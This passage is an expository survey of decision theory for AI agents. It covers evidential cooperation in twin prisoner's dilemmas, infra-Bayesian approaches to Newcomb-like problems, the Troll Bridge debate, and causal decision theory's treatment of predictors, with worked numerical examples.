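We can apply this to a single round of the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent is an exact copy and a 40% chance that it is an unrelated program. It also thinks that any program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Copies always match, so they contribute 0.3 to the probability of mutual cooperation and 0.3 to that of mutual defection. Unrelated programs contribute 0.1 to the probability of each of the four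 outcomes.

| What happens in the universe | Probability beforehand | Supposing "I cooperate" | Supposing "I defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the opponent cooperates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. When the agent supposes an action, the chance that its opponent is a copy stays at 60%, but the agent can infer what a copy would do. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates whenever it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

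Meulemans and colleagues also describe two copies that play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Suppose each starts with a 25% belief that the other is a copy. Both defect in the first round. A copy was certain to do the same, while an unrelated opponent had a one-half chance of defecting, so the belief rises to 40%. If half of the unrelated programs that defected once would defect again, the belief rises to 57% after a second mutual defection. The agents cooperate from the third round on.

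In general, let α be the probability that each agent initially assigns to the other being its copy, and let m be the prior probability that a program would have defected in every round so far. The agents start to cooperate once α exceeds m / (1 + m). If half the prior weight is on programs that always defect, m never falls below 1/2, so the threshold never falls below 1/3, and agents that start with α at 25% defect forever. Occam's razor is an argument for a high α, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

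### Is this evidential decision theory?

Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential decision theory (EDT), partly because it allows cooperation between similar agents and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions. They explain where an agent's conditional probabilities might come from and when they become accurate. If the prior gives some weight to the true universe, the agent's predictions of its observations and its own actions converge to the truth.

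They measure "functional similarity" by comparing the probability of a universe with what it would be if the agent's policy and surroundings were unrelated. In the example, mutual cooperation has a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.25. But they acknowledge that the measure picks up any correlation, whether or not similar programs produce it. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer could produce the same number, so the framework does not distinguish a copy from a lesion. Its agents should therefore pay in XOR Blackmail, because once a letter has arrived, every universe in which the agent refuses contains a disaster.

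An agent can even be wrong about the direction of dependence without acting differently. The paper describes a second agent that considers only causal hypotheses, including one in which its own action causes the opponent to do the same. With suitable probabilities, this agent also learns to cooperate. Its hypothesis is causally false and, according to the paper, a high prior for it is harder to justify, but both agents behave alike in this game. The false hypothesis would matter if, for instance, somebody altered one of the twins before they played.

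Difficulties return when the agent knows its own program. An action with probability zero has no conditional expectation, so every action must keep some probability after every history. Including a universe in which the agent acts at random is enough to ensure this. But if that were the only universe in which the agent might still take a given action, the agent would judge the action by what happens there. This is much like judging the best action by what happens when a cosmic ray strikes the agent's circuits.

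The paper defines conditional expectations as limits for an agent that has become certain of its action. Suppose an agent believes that both players will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. Given that the agent defects, its opponent defects too, however small ε is. This conditional belief stays the same as ε shrinks to zero, so cooperating is best in the limit.

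But we could instead give the probability ε to the case where only the agent defects. Then, if the agent defected, its opponent would cooperate and the agent would get 3. As ε goes to 0, both series of beliefs approach certainty that both players cooperate, so that certainty does not determine what would happen if the agent defected. In a version of the theory that judges counterfactuals by a common standard, Meulemans and colleagues supply a distribution from outside that represents how the agents are related. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise assume that their agent is given a graph of logical dependence.

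An agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take can also stay wrong. The paper proves that in its general setting, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. An agent can keep taking the five because it is certain that the ten would bring nothing, just as it could in the market with the rich trader. The paper recommends exploration and suggests adapting Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as though it were true.

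### Guarantees instead of counterfactuals

Bayesian agents need a prior that includes the truth, but the world may be more complicated than any hypothesis they can consider. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle this problem. According to the introduction to an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021), the theory also covers environments that can simulate an agent and treat it according to what it will do later.

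An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows a set of environments, and the agent judges each policy by the worst of them, which can differ from policy to policy. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a predictor foresees the agent's policy and puts at least $900,000 in the opaque box if the agent one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes. One-boxing then guarantees $900,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent does not need to know exactly how much is in the box. Nor does it need to ask what would happen if its actual program returned something else, because the hypothesis already specifies how the box's contents depend on the policy.

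Kosoy regards this as essentially a solution to the problem of counterfactuals. She says that these agents behave like updateless agents in all Newcomb-like problems and pay in counterfactual mugging. If several hypotheses fit what the agent has seen, the most optimistic one has decisive influence. This resembles the inductive agents that test any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than their own estimate. Kosoy's clearest sufficient condition for learning is that the environment contains no traps.

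The theory can also treat computations as things to observe. In an extension that Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, an agent can learn that a certain program predicts its actions. Learning that its own source code is A is then much like learning that a predictor uses A to predict it. The dependence comes from the agent's hypotheses and experience, so the designer does not have to derive the direction of the dependence from logic.

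Demski replied that Troll Bridge is hard even to state for an infra-Bayesian agent. The problem requires an agent whose probabilities respect logic. An infra-Bayesian agent's probabilities do not have to, so a proof that crossing is bad need not affect its choice. If the troll punishes exploration instead, the agent faces only the milder problem that other learners face.

Kosoy asked for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it did not respect logic, and Demski had none. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what would result. Demski's point is a weak objection for someone who only wants an agent to earn good rewards, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how an agent should use proofs about its own actions.

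### Staying with physical causation

Defenders of ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) think the search for logical counterfactuals starts from a mistake. They hold the prediction fixed, even if it comes from the same program as the act, and take both boxes.

This view avoids backward enforcement in mathematics, because no physical act changes a mathematical fact. A causal agent confident that arithmetic is consistent crosses Troll Bridge. Determinism still raises the question of what to hold fixed, and some causal theorists leave the answer to context.

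Causal theorists can also explain why training people to one-box might benefit them. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) represents each variable by an equation that gives its physical causes. One variable is the agent's decision theory, which affects the agent's act and may also affect the prediction, because the predictor might notice the agent's eye movements or brain activity. The act does not affect the prediction, so a causal agent two-boxes even if its model of the situation is entirely correct.

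A policymaker who could teach everyone the same decision theory faces a different question. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow CDT instead of EDT. If EDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box, CDT gains x on average and loses zΔ. It does better overall only if

Δ < x / z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, training in CDT loses money on average if it raises the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing by more than 0.001. If she considers only age, sex and education, and training does not change her prediction, CDT comes out $1,000 ahead. Such a predictor can be accurate in the existing population without noticing a change in how people decide. If training raises the probability by 0.5, CDT comes out $499,000 behind.

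Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises its own expected counterfactual utility instead of the population's average. If smoking is better for 70% of people and worse for the other 30%, everyone who follows CDT as Sjölander defines it smokes, while each person who follows personal decision theory chooses correctly. Sjölander proves that personal decision theory does best if agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. A predictor who detects the decision theory itself violates the second condition. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following personal decision theory two-boxes and does no better than one following CDT.

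None of this requires logical counterfactuals. Changing how people decide has a physical effect on what the predictor sees, and changing a program before copying it has a physical effect on both twins. But two programmers who have never been in contact might happen to write the same program, and changing one copy would then have no physical effect on the other. If the two programs were causal agents playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other, they would therefore defect, and a causal theorist has to accept that each gets 1 instead of 2.
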